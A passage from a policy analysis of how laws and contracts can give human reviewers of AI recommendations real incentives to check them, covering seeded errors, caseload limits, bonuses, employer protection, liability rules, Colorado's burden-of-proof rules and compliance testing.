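A seeded test case can also do harm if someone mistakes it for a real one. In April 2006, the software at Atlanta's airport failed to indicate to a screener that a suspicious image was a test. Officials evacuated the security area for about two hours while they searched for a device that did not exist, and the evacuation delayed more than a hundred flights.

If a case handler at the agency approves a seeded refusal, the letter could reach a family entitled to the money. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, recommends keeping deliberate errors out of live use for this kind of reason. But seeds in a separate test only motivate people during the test. A safer way to use seeds in daily work is to copy old, closed claims under invented names and block all letters for those claim numbers. An approved seed then affects nobody, even if one of the two safeguards fails.

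A clause for the agency could read:

> At least 2% of the recommendations sent for review each month shall be wrong ones with known correct answers. The agency shall build them from closed claims, tell case handlers how often they occur, and withdraw each one before it can take effect.

Telling case handlers how often seeds occur does not weaken the incentive, because the incentive depends on their expecting to meet some.

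### Limits on caseload

A bonus can't make someone read a file carefully if their manager allows only three minutes for it. US law has dealt with a similar problem in testing for cervical cancer. Cytotechnologists examine smears of cells under a microscope. Nearly all the smears are normal, and a missed abnormality may not be discovered for years.

In 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Walt Bogdanich described high-volume laboratories that paid screeners by the slide and missed cancers. Paying by the slide rewarded speed, and the laboratories rarely rechecked slides that screeners had called normal. The reporting does not separate the effect of pay from the effects of overwork and poor supervision. Congress responded to all three in the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, which required regulators to limit how many slides a person may examine and to set criteria for rescreening.

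The resulting federal rules combine a fixed limit with checks on each person's work:

- Nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, counting all the laboratories they work for. Over an eight-hour day, that is 4.8 minutes per slide. People who work shorter days have a proportionally lower limit.
- The laboratory may not use 100 as a performance target. A supervisor must set a limit for each screener based on that person's accuracy and reassess it at least every six months.
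- A second qualified person must re-examine at least 10% of the cases that screeners call negative, including some from patients at higher risk, before the laboratory reports the results.
- The laboratory must record how many slides each person examines and how many hours they spend on them.

These rules limit how much a screener can earn by rushing, though they do not ban pay by the slide. They also make carelessness more likely to be caught, because a colleague may recheck slides the screener passed as normal.

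#### How computer-assisted slides count

The limit dates from before computers helped to screen slides. Imaging systems now pick out the parts of a slide most likely to be abnormal, and the cytotechnologist looks at those first. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* explains how US regulators and the College of American Pathologists agreed to count this work. If the cytotechnologist looks only at the selected areas and finds nothing abnormal, the work counts as half a slide. If they see something abnormal, they must examine the whole slide, and the work counts as one and a half slides.

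A screener who never found anything could therefore review 200 slides in a day, at 2.4 minutes each. A slide that needed a full examination would use up 7.2 minutes of the daily allowance. This removes one reason to overlook an abnormality, because the screener gets credit for the extra work. If the agency had a similar rule, an overridden file could count as two towards a case handler's workload, so writing up an error would not put them behind.

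Professionals disagreed about the slide limits. ASCT (2012), a society for cytotechnologists, pointed out that the 100-slide limit was older than automated screening and asked for flexibility as technology changed. Gill (2012), in *Automated Cytology Workload*, argued that almost any limit lower than 100 manual slides, or 200 or 170 with imaging, would be an improvement, but that changing the numbers would not be enough. A small 2010 study by Tarik Elsheikh and colleagues supports a lower limit, because screeners became significantly less accurate when they examined more than 100 slides a day with an imaging system. The American Society of Cytopathology later recommended that laboratories using automated screening average fewer than 70 slides per person per day.

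States can also set stricter limits. In August, New York's public health laboratory proposed revised standards that would limit screeners to 80 gynaecological slides in 24 hours (Wadsworth Center, 2026). An earlier proposal also counted re-examined slides towards the second reader's workload (Wadsworth Center, 2016). Without that rule, a laboratory could meet the 10% requirement by giving the second reading to someone who had already reached their limit.

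The number of cancers the federal rules prevented is hard to estimate because tests and treatment changed over the same period. Compliance is easier to check. In 2024, inspectors cited two laboratories for problems with their workload rules, including failing to adjust limits for shorter working days, which inspectors could find without examining any slides.

#### What a similar rule would do at the agency

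The agency's prescriptive clause already limits case handlers to eight files an hour. Adding the other half of the smear rules would require a second person to reread 10% of the approved recommendations, about 1,000 a month, which would take 100 hours.

Suppose seven case handlers share the work and the second reader catches 70% of the errors in the files given a second reading. Over six months, the second reader would find about 11 errors missed by a case handler who only glances at files, and about four missed by one who reads carefully. One month's results would be too few to judge anyone by, which is a good reason to copy the six-month interval as well. The agency could then lower the hourly limit for case handlers who miss many errors, or give them more training.

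Case handlers could still get around the limit by glancing at each file and waiting, or they might waste the time because the work is tedious. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers. Participants often tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops included only four groups of three and explored how people experienced the task, not which method caught more errors. Still, the findings suggest that a longer time limit works better with guidance on where to look.

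### Bonuses for deciding independently

An employer can also pay reviewers to form their own opinion. *When Thinking Pays Off* adds a bonus, θ (theta), to the model in which a reviewer either accepts the AI's answer or works one out. They earn it only if they work out the answer themselves and get it right. The reviewer then accepts the AI's answer if:

P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ × P_H − λ)/(γ + β)

A bonus of λ/P_H, the reviewer's effort divided by their chance of being right, cancels the effect of effort on their decision. In the earlier example, the reviewer is right 95% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, the effort is 1 and the stake is 10. Without a bonus, the reviewer accepts the AI's output. With a bonus of about 1.05, they accept it only if the AI is at least 95% accurate, so they do the work themselves.

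The paper tested this with 180 online participants in three groups of 60. They had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then chose to follow that answer or classify the photograph themselves. Participants in every group could earn up to £1.80 from their answers, but the payment rules differed between groups.

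| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a correct answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Extra for solving it correctly oneself | None | 3p on every photograph | 6p, only where the AI had low confidence |
| Share of AI answers accepted without solving | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
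| Average number of photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people accept far fewer answers without trying, which is the clearest result. The effect on accuracy is much less certain. The paper reports the overall differences as highly significant, but each is only about a tenth of a standard deviation, which could easily be chance with groups of 60 people. The gain from the targeted bonus on photographs where people usually beat the AI is larger and more promising, but needs repeating with more participants.

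The targeted bonus also made the task more mentally demanding and slowed people down. Multiplying accuracy by the number of photographs completed gives about 16 correct answers per person without a bonus, 17 with the flat bonus and 15 with the targeted one. An employer that cares about output per hour might prefer the flat bonus, even though it slightly reduced accuracy.

Some participants earned the bonus without much thought by clicking to solve the task themselves and then giving the AI's answer. Answers matched the AI's in this way 45% of the time with the flat bonus, 32% with the targeted one and 17% with none. These figures overstate the gaming, because some of these people must have worked out the answer themselves and agreed with the AI. But several participants said they chose to solve tasks for the extra money even when they agreed with the AI.

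The agency would find it harder to prevent copying, because its case handlers would see the recommendation while they read the file. To earn a bonus for "independent" decisions, they could open the file, wait and then agree with the recommendation. Hiding the recommendation until they had decided would make copying harder, but deciding first did not help the physicians in the heart-sound experiment. If the agency pays a bonus at all, it makes more sense to pay it for errors found, and only in the 1,000 files where the system is least confident.

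### The same paperwork for accepting and overriding

Some systems, reportedly including the UK Home Office's immigration tool, require reviewers to give reasons when they override a recommendation but not when they accept one. A rule could remove this difference by requiring reasons in both cases or in neither.

Nobody seems to have tested equal paperwork on people who review AI outputs, but a medical trial shows how strongly one-sided paperwork can affect decisions. In a study of 47 US primary care practices published in 2016, Daniella Meeker and colleagues prompted doctors to justify prescribing antibiotics for infections that antibiotics don't help. The justification then appeared in the patient's record. Inappropriate prescriptions fell from 23% to 5% of visits among doctors who got the prompt, and from 24% to 13% among those who didn't.

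That trial was meant to discourage the prescription. A form that appears only when a reviewer overrides the machine could discourage overrides in the same way, even if the designer didn't intend it. The size of the effect may differ, because the doctors were also putting their names to a decision they knew was doubtful.

Some evidence also supports asking reviewers to justify themselves in general. In another flight simulation, Skitka and colleagues told some participants that they would have to account for their overall performance or their accuracy. These participants made fewer automation bias errors than people who did not expect to explain themselves.

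If reviewers had to give reasons for every decision and each explanation took three minutes, the agency would spend 500 hours a month on all 10,000 recommendations. Reviewers would also soon paste in a standard sentence or let software write one. Requiring no reasons would save this time, but claimants and inspectors would have no explanations to read.

A less time-consuming option is to ask case handlers for their reasons in a random 5% of cases, whichever way they decided, and only after they have decided. This would take about 25 hours a month. Case handlers would not know in advance which decisions they would have to explain, so they would have some reason to read every file. This would work only if someone read the explanations and compared a few with the files.

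Equal paperwork does not remove the extra blame for a wrong override.

### Protection from the employer

A rule can reduce that blame by forbidding employers to punish reviewers for doing their job. Article 10 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), the Platform Work Directive, does this for people who oversee the automated systems of delivery, ride-hailing and other work platforms.

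The article requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee the effects of automated decisions on workers. These staff must have the competence, training and authority to do the job, including the power to override decisions. They must also have "protection from dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment" for doing this work. If they find that decisions have infringed workers' rights, the platform must take steps to prevent further infringements, such as changing the system or ending its use.

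Article 26 of the AI Act also requires competence, training and authority, but does not give reviewers this protection. EU data protection law has a similar rule for data protection officers, who advise organisations on compliance. An employer may not dismiss or penalise them for performing their tasks.

The protection in Article 10 mainly helps reviewers who have already found an error and are afraid to act on it. It gives other reviewers no new reason to look for errors. Employers and reviewers could also disagree about why the employer acted. A manager could discipline a case handler for missing a target of 20 files an hour, without mentioning overrides, even if the handler missed it because they were checking carefully. Article 10 does not specify who must prove the motive. A national law could require the employer to show that it had another reason, and could say that slower work caused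 by careful checking does not count.

#### Where the directive applies

A directive tells EU member states what their national laws must achieve, and it generally does not bind private companies until a state has passed such a law. Most states missed the 2 December 2026 deadline for passing these laws. The day before, three had adopted them and about half of the others were debating legislation, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). By 3 December the count had risen to four, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026). *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) identifies them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia.

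Haász adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of the directive, and that about ten other states had finished consultations or published plans. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that the Commission urged states to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". Until they do, people in most of the EU who oversee a ride-hailing app's decisions will have to rely on ordinary employment law if their employer punishes them for overriding one.

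These laws are so new that it is not yet known whether the protection makes reviewers more willing to intervene. The directive would not cover the benefits agency's case handlers, because the agency is not a work platform. They would need a similar clause in another law.

### Which measures suit which duty

Some of these measures are easy to write into law as specific acts that an inspector can check. Others need to be adapted to the task, so they are better left to an organisation that must meet a measured target.

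| Measure | In a prescriptive clause | In support of a functional clause |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | A minimum rate, and a duty to withdraw every seed | The organisation chooses the kinds of error and where to place them |
| Caseload limit | A maximum number of files an hour | Lower limits for reviewers who miss more errors |
| Second reading | A fixed share of approved outputs | More rereading where earlier checks found errors |
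| Bonus | Hard to prescribe, because the right amount depends on the task | Payment for errors found, with a condition that prevents blanket overrides |
| Equal paperwork | The same form for accepting and overriding | The organisation chooses how often to ask for reasons |
| Protection from punishment | A ban on penalties, with the burden of proof on the employer | Needed in the law anyway, since an employer has little reason to restrict itself |

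Under the prescriptive clause for the agency, case handlers would need 1,250 hours a month to review the real files. Seeds in 2% of the files would add about 25 hours at the same pace, and rereading 10% of approvals would add another 100. The total is about 1,375 hours, which would take ten full-time staff instead of nine. This is a modest increase for checks that would give the people who must read every file a reason to do so.

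Seeded errors would matter less under the functional clause, because the agency can meet it by carefully reading only the 1,000 least certain files, where real errors are already common. Protecting case handlers from a manager who wanted fewer overrides would matter more than giving them extra errors to find.

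## Rules that make real oversight pay for the organisation

Even with a bonus for finding errors and protection from punishment, a case handler still depends on the agency for time to read. A drafter therefore also has to give the agency a reason to want errors caught. The most direct reason is money, and we can work out the amount needed from the agency's numbers.

### What a missed error would have to cost

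Careful checking takes about 7.5 more hours than glancing for each additional error it corrects. If an hour of a case handler's time costs the agency €30, including taxes and pension contributions, each additional correction costs about €225. Careful checking is then cheaper than glancing if the agency expects to lose more than €225 for each wrong recommendation it approves. If the system is wrong only 0.2% of the time, each additional correction takes 75 hours, and the break-even loss rises to €2,250.

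These are expected amounts, meaning the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it. If only one missed error in 20 is discovered, the penalty for each discovered error has to be €4,500, or €45,000 with the better system.

The agency can also use the confidence figure described earlier to select which files to read. Selecting 1,000 files this way captures three-quarters of the errors. The table shows how high the expected penalty per missed error must be before each step saves the agency money. It assumes that each careful check takes six minutes and that the confidence figure works equally well for the better system.

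| Step | 2% of recommendations wrong | 0.2% of recommendations wrong |
|---|---|---|
| From glancing at everything to checking everything | €225 | €2,250 |
| From glancing at everything to checking the 1,000 least certain files | €30 | €300 |
| From checking those 1,000 files to checking the other 9,000 as well | about €810 | about €8,100 |

An expected penalty of €225 would therefore lead the organisation to read the riskiest files but only glance at the other 9,000. It would read all of them only if the expected penalty exceeded €810.

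A penalty that matches the harm lets the agency skip files that aren't worth checking, which a fixed minimum time per file does not. The legislature therefore doesn't have to raise the penalty tenfold when the system improves. Suppose a wrong decision costs a claimant €1,000 on average, and the agency expects to pay that amount for each one it fails to catch. It would check every file while the system is wrong 2% of the time, but only the 1,000 least certain files once the error rate falls to 0.2%, because reading the rest would cost more than the harm it prevented.

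If careful case handlers wrongly overrode 0.7% of correct recommendations, and the agency paid a penalty for every wrong decision, the break-even penalty for checking everything would rise from €225 to about €475. With the better system, no penalty would make checking everything worthwhile, because careful checks would add more errors than they removed. A penalty only for missed errors would hide this problem, since the agency would pay nothing for the errors its case handlers added.

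### Fines under the AI Act

Article 99 of the AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for providers and deployers that breach their main duties. For small firms, the limit is the lower of the two. Authorities must consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent, and may also consider what the organisation gained or saved by it.

These limits are high compared with the savings from poor oversight. The agency saves about €29,000 a month, or €350,000 a year, by glancing. A 2.3% chance each year of a €15 million fine would cancel that out. A fine of €500,000, which is more plausible for one agency, would need a 70% chance each year to do the same.

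However, the fines are for breaches of duty, not for errors that reviewers miss. An agency that trained its case handlers and then set a target of 20 files an hour could argue that it had complied with Article 26. An authority would have to persuade a court that the "support" the article requires includes enough time to check each file.

Each member state decides how far to fine its own authorities, so public bodies may face no fines. Where a state does fine them, the money moves from one public budget to another. A legislature that wanted a public agency to bear the cost could make it compensate the wronged claimant instead. That would also give claimants a reason to report errors, making discovery more likely.

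### Who pays when a person has signed

Compensation claims could also make errors expensive, but human approval of a decision can make them harder to pursue. In most legal systems an employer has to pay for harm its employees negligently cause at work, so the case handler's approval doesn't free the agency from liability. But the approval does help the software provider, which can argue that the case handler had full power to reject the recommendation and chose to accept it.

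The AI Liability Directive proposed in 2022 would have made poor oversight more expensive for both providers and deployers. It would have let courts presume a causal link between a defendant's breach of duty and what an AI system did. The relevant breaches included a provider designing a high-risk system that people could not oversee effectively, and a deployer failing to monitor the system as its instructions required.

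But the preamble excluded harm from a human decision where the AI had only given advice, on the grounds that a claimant could trace such harm to a person, as in a case without AI. That is true if the person considered the file. If a case handler approved a refusal in ten seconds, the reasons for the refusal are in the software, and the claimant faces the same difficulty of proof that the directive was meant to solve.

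The Commission dropped the proposal from its work programme on 11 February 2025, and *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reports no successor. Member states must put the EU's revised Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It lets courts presume that a product was defective or caused the harm where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss, so it would not help a family wrongly refused a benefit.

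*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) warns against making the reviewer a "scapegoat" for failures outside their control. It distinguishes people who can only stop a process, people who make one choice at the end of it, and people who contribute throughout. The last group has the most influence, but its involvement makes the result harder to predict and explain. The paper concludes that no arrangement can make responsibility and explanation equally clear. A rule that holds the organisation liable regardless of which of its people or machines went wrong largely avoids this problem, because the claimant doesn't have to find out which one was at fault.

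The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a new law on automated decisions, requires courts hearing claims of unlawful discrimination to divide liability between a system's developer and its deployer according to their relative fault. It also voids contract terms that shift liability for a company's own discriminatory acts to the other party, so neither company can use its bargaining power to escape the cost of its own carelessness. Both may still insure themselves, which weakens the incentive to oversee systems well unless insurers charge more for poor oversight.

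### How large a contractual penalty can be

Organisations can also create penalties by contract. For example, the agency could hire an outside firm to review its files and require the firm to pay for each error it misses. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* models how large such a promised payment can be when courts limit what they will enforce.

The promised payment must exceed the client's loss because clients cannot prove every failure. If each failure causes a loss of €1,000 and the client can prove only half of them, the firm must promise €2,000 for each failure the client proves, so that the client recovers its losses on average. If the client checks the work with a tool built on the same AI model as the firm's, both may make the same mistakes, and the client would then prove fewer failures. If it could prove only 40%, the firm would have to promise €2,500. The firm must also be able to afford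 the payment, and a court must be willing to enforce it.

Courts in many countries refuse to enforce contractual penalties far above the actual loss. Since a 2015 UK Supreme Court judgment, English courts have instead asked whether the sum is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the party claiming it. Keeping capable human reviewers behind an AI system might be such an interest. In the model, a court recognises this interest only if the promises on the market show which firms have capable reviewers. Promises can show this only if people already expect courts to enforce more than the actual loss.

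This circular relationship has two possible stable outcomes. If everyone expects courts to award only the actual loss, no firm can make a convincing promise, and courts see no interest worth protecting. If people expect courts to enforce larger sums, firms can make convincing promises, and courts have a reason to uphold them. The paper puts the tipping point for England at 1.77 times the loss. It estimates that in the United States and Austria, the only stable outcome is for courts to award the actual loss.

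A shortage of insurance can push a market past the tipping point. If insurers stop covering AI failures for long enough, and firms can no longer afford to pay 1.77 times the loss, expectations fall to compensation for the loss alone and stay there even after cover returns. A brief interruption has no lasting effect. Some insurers began to exclude generative AI in January 2026.

A computer has checked the core of the proof, but the legal inputs are estimates chosen to fit legal sources rather than measured from a sample of disputes. According to the paper, no court is known to have recognised human oversight capability as a legitimate interest. The model covers promises between businesses, so it sets no limit on a regulator's fines. It also does not apply where clients can verify the work with certainty.

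Parties can also avoid the penalty doctrine by building the incentive into the price, because the doctrine applies only to sums due for breaking a contract. The agency could pay the firm a low basic fee plus an amount for each confirmed error it catches. In the model, the harm from a strict doctrine is never greater than the cost of drafting such alternatives. This approach is also safer for the agency, because a wrongly refused benefit may cost it nothing, and damages set as a multiple of its loss would then give the firm no incentive.

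### Making the organisation prove that review was real

Fines and damages are weak incentives when the organisation holds all the evidence about its own review. Colorado has responded by shifting part of the burden of proof. Senate Bill 26-189 applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 about jobs, housing, loans, public benefits and several other matters. Its duties apply to anyone "doing business in Colorado", so it is arguable whether they cover state agencies.

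The law covers a system if its output "materially influences" a decision, which means the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. Deployers must tell people that they use such a system. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, they must explain the system's role in it. The person affected can then ask them to correct wrong data and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", to provide a meaningful human review.

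The statute defines that review in more detail than most laws do. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, consider the available relevant primary evidence, and have enough information to understand the output's limits and the main factors behind it. The reviewer must also not "default to the system output". This last condition is functional, and it addresses a failure that most oversight laws don't mention.

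#### The presumption and the evidence against it

The Attorney General adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes their central provision, Rule 6.2. Under this rule, a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person is "presumed to Materially Influence" the decision if the deployer reviewed it before or during the decision-making process. An employer whose recruiter saw a score must therefore show that it did not materially influence the decision.

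The table lists the kinds of evidence that count, according to Staney. The other two columns are inferences about what an employer would keep and where the evidence could mislead.

| Evidence | Records that would supply it | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information other than the output | Notes on interviews, work samples or documents | Notes can repeat what the system found |
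| They had the time reasonably necessary | Caseloads and time spent per file | People can wait without reading |
| They had authority to conduct their own review | Written powers and instructions | Managers may discourage its use |
| They had expertise in the subject | Qualifications and training | Experts also glance |
| The employer made a decision that was not consistent with the output | A log of overrides | An employer can override a few cases for show |

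In the rules' hiring example, a manager interviews the candidates, reads their work samples and sees their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but evidence that the manager did the interviews and read the samples can probably rebut it. If the manager simply hires the candidate with the highest score, no evidence can rebut the presumption.

The requirement about time could matter most, because a manager's targets can be used as evidence. A written target of 20 files an hour leaves three minutes for each, so it would undermine any claim that case handlers had six. An employer that wants to use this defence has to lower the target first.

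#### What a nominal reviewer is still worth

California's privacy regulations do not cover a tool if there is enough human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, contrasts this with Colorado's broader test, which covers tools that only "guide or assist" a decision. In Colorado, an organisation gains nothing by putting a person in the process unless it can prove what that person did.

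That makes a sham review less useful, but it doesn't make careful review the least time-consuming choice. If the benefits agency were subject to the law, it could check every file carefully, which would take 972 more hours a month than glancing at them, and try to rebut the presumption. Or it could accept that the law applies, glance at the files, send the notices automatically and review decisions when claimants ask. If each requested review took an hour, this would take less time unless more than 972 claimants a month asked for one.

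Most deployers in that position would probably accept the law's duties. Claimants would still benefit because they would learn about the system and could have their cases properly reviewed again. Staney reports that the deployer must confirm a request for review within ten days and finish the review within 45, and that AI "may not assist" in it. But errors would remain in the files of people who did not request a review.

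#### Objections and replies

Business groups objected to the presumption while the Attorney General was drafting it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the presumption confused correlation with causation. The October draft applied it when the output was "consistent with the outcome". It would therefore apply even when a trained reviewer independently reached the same answer as the machine, which would penalise accuracy and remove the incentive to review.

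The first part of this objection was sound, because careful reviewers of an accurate system nearly always agree with its output. The adopted wording that Staney quotes depends on whether the deployer saw the output, not on whether the deployer agreed with it. The claim about incentives is weaker, because independent review is the main way to rebut the presumption.

Crenshaw also wrote that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override. But its definition also requires primary evidence and forbids defaulting to the output, so rules on those points do not go beyond the statute.

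CCIA (2026), a technology industry group, had asked for the opposite presumption, under which general-purpose AI tools would not trigger the law where a human "retains full decision authority", even if that person refers to the output. Organisations would again have benefited from having a nominal reviewer, because someone who approves every file unread can also have full authority.

The cost of compliance is a more serious objection. AFSA (2026), which represents consumer lenders, said that businesses might have two months or less between the final rules and the start date. They would have to find and train qualified reviewers in that time, give them access to primary evidence and set up records. Crenshaw complained that the Attorney General had published no estimate of the costs. The Attorney General offered to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw pointed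 out that such a statement isn't binding.

The drafting had already shifted in businesses' favour. The August draft offered two versions of the presumption, and the Attorney General chose the second, which Byte Back (2026) judged would be easier for businesses to rebut with their existing workflows. EPIC, a privacy group, joined consumer organisations in asking for stronger rules.

The law's effect may depend on enforcement, which only the Attorney General can carry out. Colorado's consumer protection law allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, far above the agency's break-even point, but these would be for missing notices and reviews, not for missed errors. Until 2030, a company also gets 60 days to fix a violation if the Attorney General thinks it can be fixed, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. For the first budget year, the legislature gave the Attorney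 General's department $46,190, assuming the work would need two-fifths of one full-time employee.

Even that work cannot start yet. The AI company xAI sued over the law's predecessor in April 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). Staney reports that a court order suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules, and that the adopted rules are not yet final.

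### Evidence before use

All these measures apply after an organisation has started using a system. Green's survey found that oversight policies rested on little evidence, and he would require government agencies to justify using a system before they adopt it. He calls this "institutional oversight" and divides it into two stages.

In the first stage, the agency must justify using the algorithm at all. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights, is poorly suited to the decision or is untrustworthy, the agency may not use it, even with a human reviewer. The agency must also provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. In the second stage, the agency publishes this justification, and may not use the algorithm until the public has had a chance to review the justification and a democratic process has approved it.

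This changes the agency's incentives because it gets no savings until it has the evidence. Suppose a case handler needs 15 minutes to decide a claim without AI. Deciding all 10,000 claims this way would take 2,500 hours a month, compared with 1,000 hours for careful checks of the AI's recommendations. At €30 an hour, each month of delay costs the agency €45,000, which gives it a good reason to pay for a trial of its reviewers. Under an ordinary oversight duty, the agency would gain nothing from a trial and would risk finding that its reviewers perform poorly.

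The incentive disappears once the agency wins approval. The agency could run the trial with careful case handlers and then raise the hourly target, saving another 972 hours a month. Approval should therefore expire after a fixed period, and sooner if the agency changes the workload or the provider changes the system.

Delay can also hurt the people the rule is meant to protect. Green acknowledges evidence that algorithms can predict some outcomes more accurately and fairly than public servants. If the agency's case handlers make more errors alone than with the system, every month spent waiting for approval leaves more claimants with wrong decisions. A limited trial on real claims, in which a person fully decides each claim before any decision takes effect, would reduce that harm.

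Democratic approval can fail to protect people who claim benefits, because they are usually a minority, and voters and councillors may care more about the benefits budget than about wrongful refusals. Publication at least gives claimants' representatives something specific to challenge. A legislature can also require a minimum catch rate that no vote may waive.

### Reviewers outside the chain of command

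A reviewer whose manager gains from quick approvals has a conflict of interest that training cannot remove. In a 2023 article, the legal scholar Johann Laux proposed "institutionalised distrust", which means designing oversight on the assumption that reviewers are fallible, as democracies do with officials. Under his principles, AI overseers should have to justify what they do, serve limited terms, decide collectively, have limited powers, work transparently and answer to courts and other bodies.

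The most useful application for the benefits agency would be a separate review unit with its own budget. A ministry could fund 1,000 hours of careful checks a month and forbid the agency to spend the money on anything else. The agency would then save no money by making reviewers read files faster, and the manager responsible for the backlog could not set the reviewers' targets.

The best evidence for this kind of separation comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. In an experiment with 473 plants, reported in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some of the plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck part of their work. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited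 reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show that independence alone would have worked. Making the reviewers of an AI system independent removes a reason to approve its output, but it doesn't give them a reason to read it carefully. A reviewer who finds one error in seven hours can get just as bored in a separate unit as in the agency, so the rechecks are probably as important as the separate budget.

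Separation also has drawbacks. Independent reviewers know less than the agency's own staff about how it gathers evidence, so they may send back files that a colleague could have resolved by asking a question. The agency may also take less care over its work if it can leave errors for another unit to find. Charging the agency's budget for each error the unit finds would give it a reason to take care, and the unit's employees would have no reason to hide errors as long as their pay didn't depend on the agency's goodwill.

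### A named executive

Financial regulators have suggested relying less on a person in the loop. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators, think retaining overall accountability is more important. Under this approach, an organisation could choose how to control its AI system, but a senior person would answer for the result.

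The UK already regulates banks this way. Since 2016, each senior manager has had a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks the rules in that manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. This puts the duty on the people who set budgets and targets, rather than on reviewers who have to accept them.

The case of TSB, a British bank, shows how regulators can hold an executive personally responsible for overseeing technology. In 2018, TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not get into their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The following year, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to supervise the supplier. An executive who accepted a software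 firm's word that case handlers could catch the system's errors would be in a similar position.

The case also shows the limits of personal liability. The personal fine came five years after a failure that customers noticed within hours. Wrongful refusals attract far less attention, so an executive may expect never to answer for them. An executive can also try to meet the functional standard of "reasonable steps" with policies and meeting minutes. In 2013 Parliament legislated to make senior bankers prove that they had taken such steps, much as Colorado now does with deployers, but it abandoned the requirement before it took effect.

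A drafter can make the executive's duty harder to meet on paper by tying it to facts the executive controls:

> The agency shall name a board member who certifies each quarter that case handlers had enough time to examine their assigned files. The certificate shall state the hourly targets in force and the measured catch rate.

An executive who signed this with a target of 20 files an hour would be endorsing a figure that contradicts the certificate.

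## Testing whether the oversight works

A board member who certifies a catch rate needs someone to measure it, and an auditor, regulator or court then has to judge whether the figure amounts to compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes methods that range from an auditor's checklist to a trial with real reviewers. In the trial, the reviewers oversee the system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice wrong outputs and override them correctly.

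### What checklists and trials can establish

Checklists are cheap and familiar to auditors. Langer and colleagues give sample items based on Article 14 of the AI Act, such as whether the reviewer has had adequate training and whether there is a stop button. The benefits agency could tick both items even if its case handlers only glanced at each file.

A trial would reveal when overseers only glance at the system's outputs, but it takes more resources. Langer and colleagues point out that it requires people with a background in psychology or human-computer interaction, and that results from one workplace may not apply to another.

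| | Checklist | Trial with real reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Functional duty | Whether the organisation has the means to achieve the result, such as training and an override button | Whether reviewers achieve the result |
| Prescriptive duty | Whether records show the required act | Whether the act does any good, which may not affect compliance |

Suppose two officers separately confirm every facial recognition match, as Article 14(5) requires, and a trial finds that the second officer rarely catches a mistake. The deployer may still have complied, because the rule requires a second check but doesn't specify what share of mistakes it must catch. The finding would matter more to a legislature deciding whether to keep the rule.

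Article 14(4) lists what overseers must be able to do, so a compliance trial should include a condition that gives them enough time. Suppose the agency's case handlers catch 70% of errors with six minutes per file, but only 5% under their usual hourly target. The provider has supplied a system that people can oversee, and the agency is preventing them from doing so. If they catch 5% in both conditions, the problem may be the display, the explanations or the training. Running both conditions helps divide responsibility between provider and deployer.

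A checklist can still identify some breaches without a trial, such as a missing override function. Written questions can also reveal faults in how an organisation divides oversight work. Gaube and colleagues designed a template for documenting who monitors an AI system and how they can intervene. When they applied it to a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that each would leave the oversight to the other.

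A recent checklist for recruitment systems is very thorough but does not cover how well reviewers perform. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's software developers and compliance staff to turn Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV of the Act into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. The questions on Article 14 cover matters such as training, interface design and how the system logs overrides, but none is about the share of wrong outputs that overseers catch.

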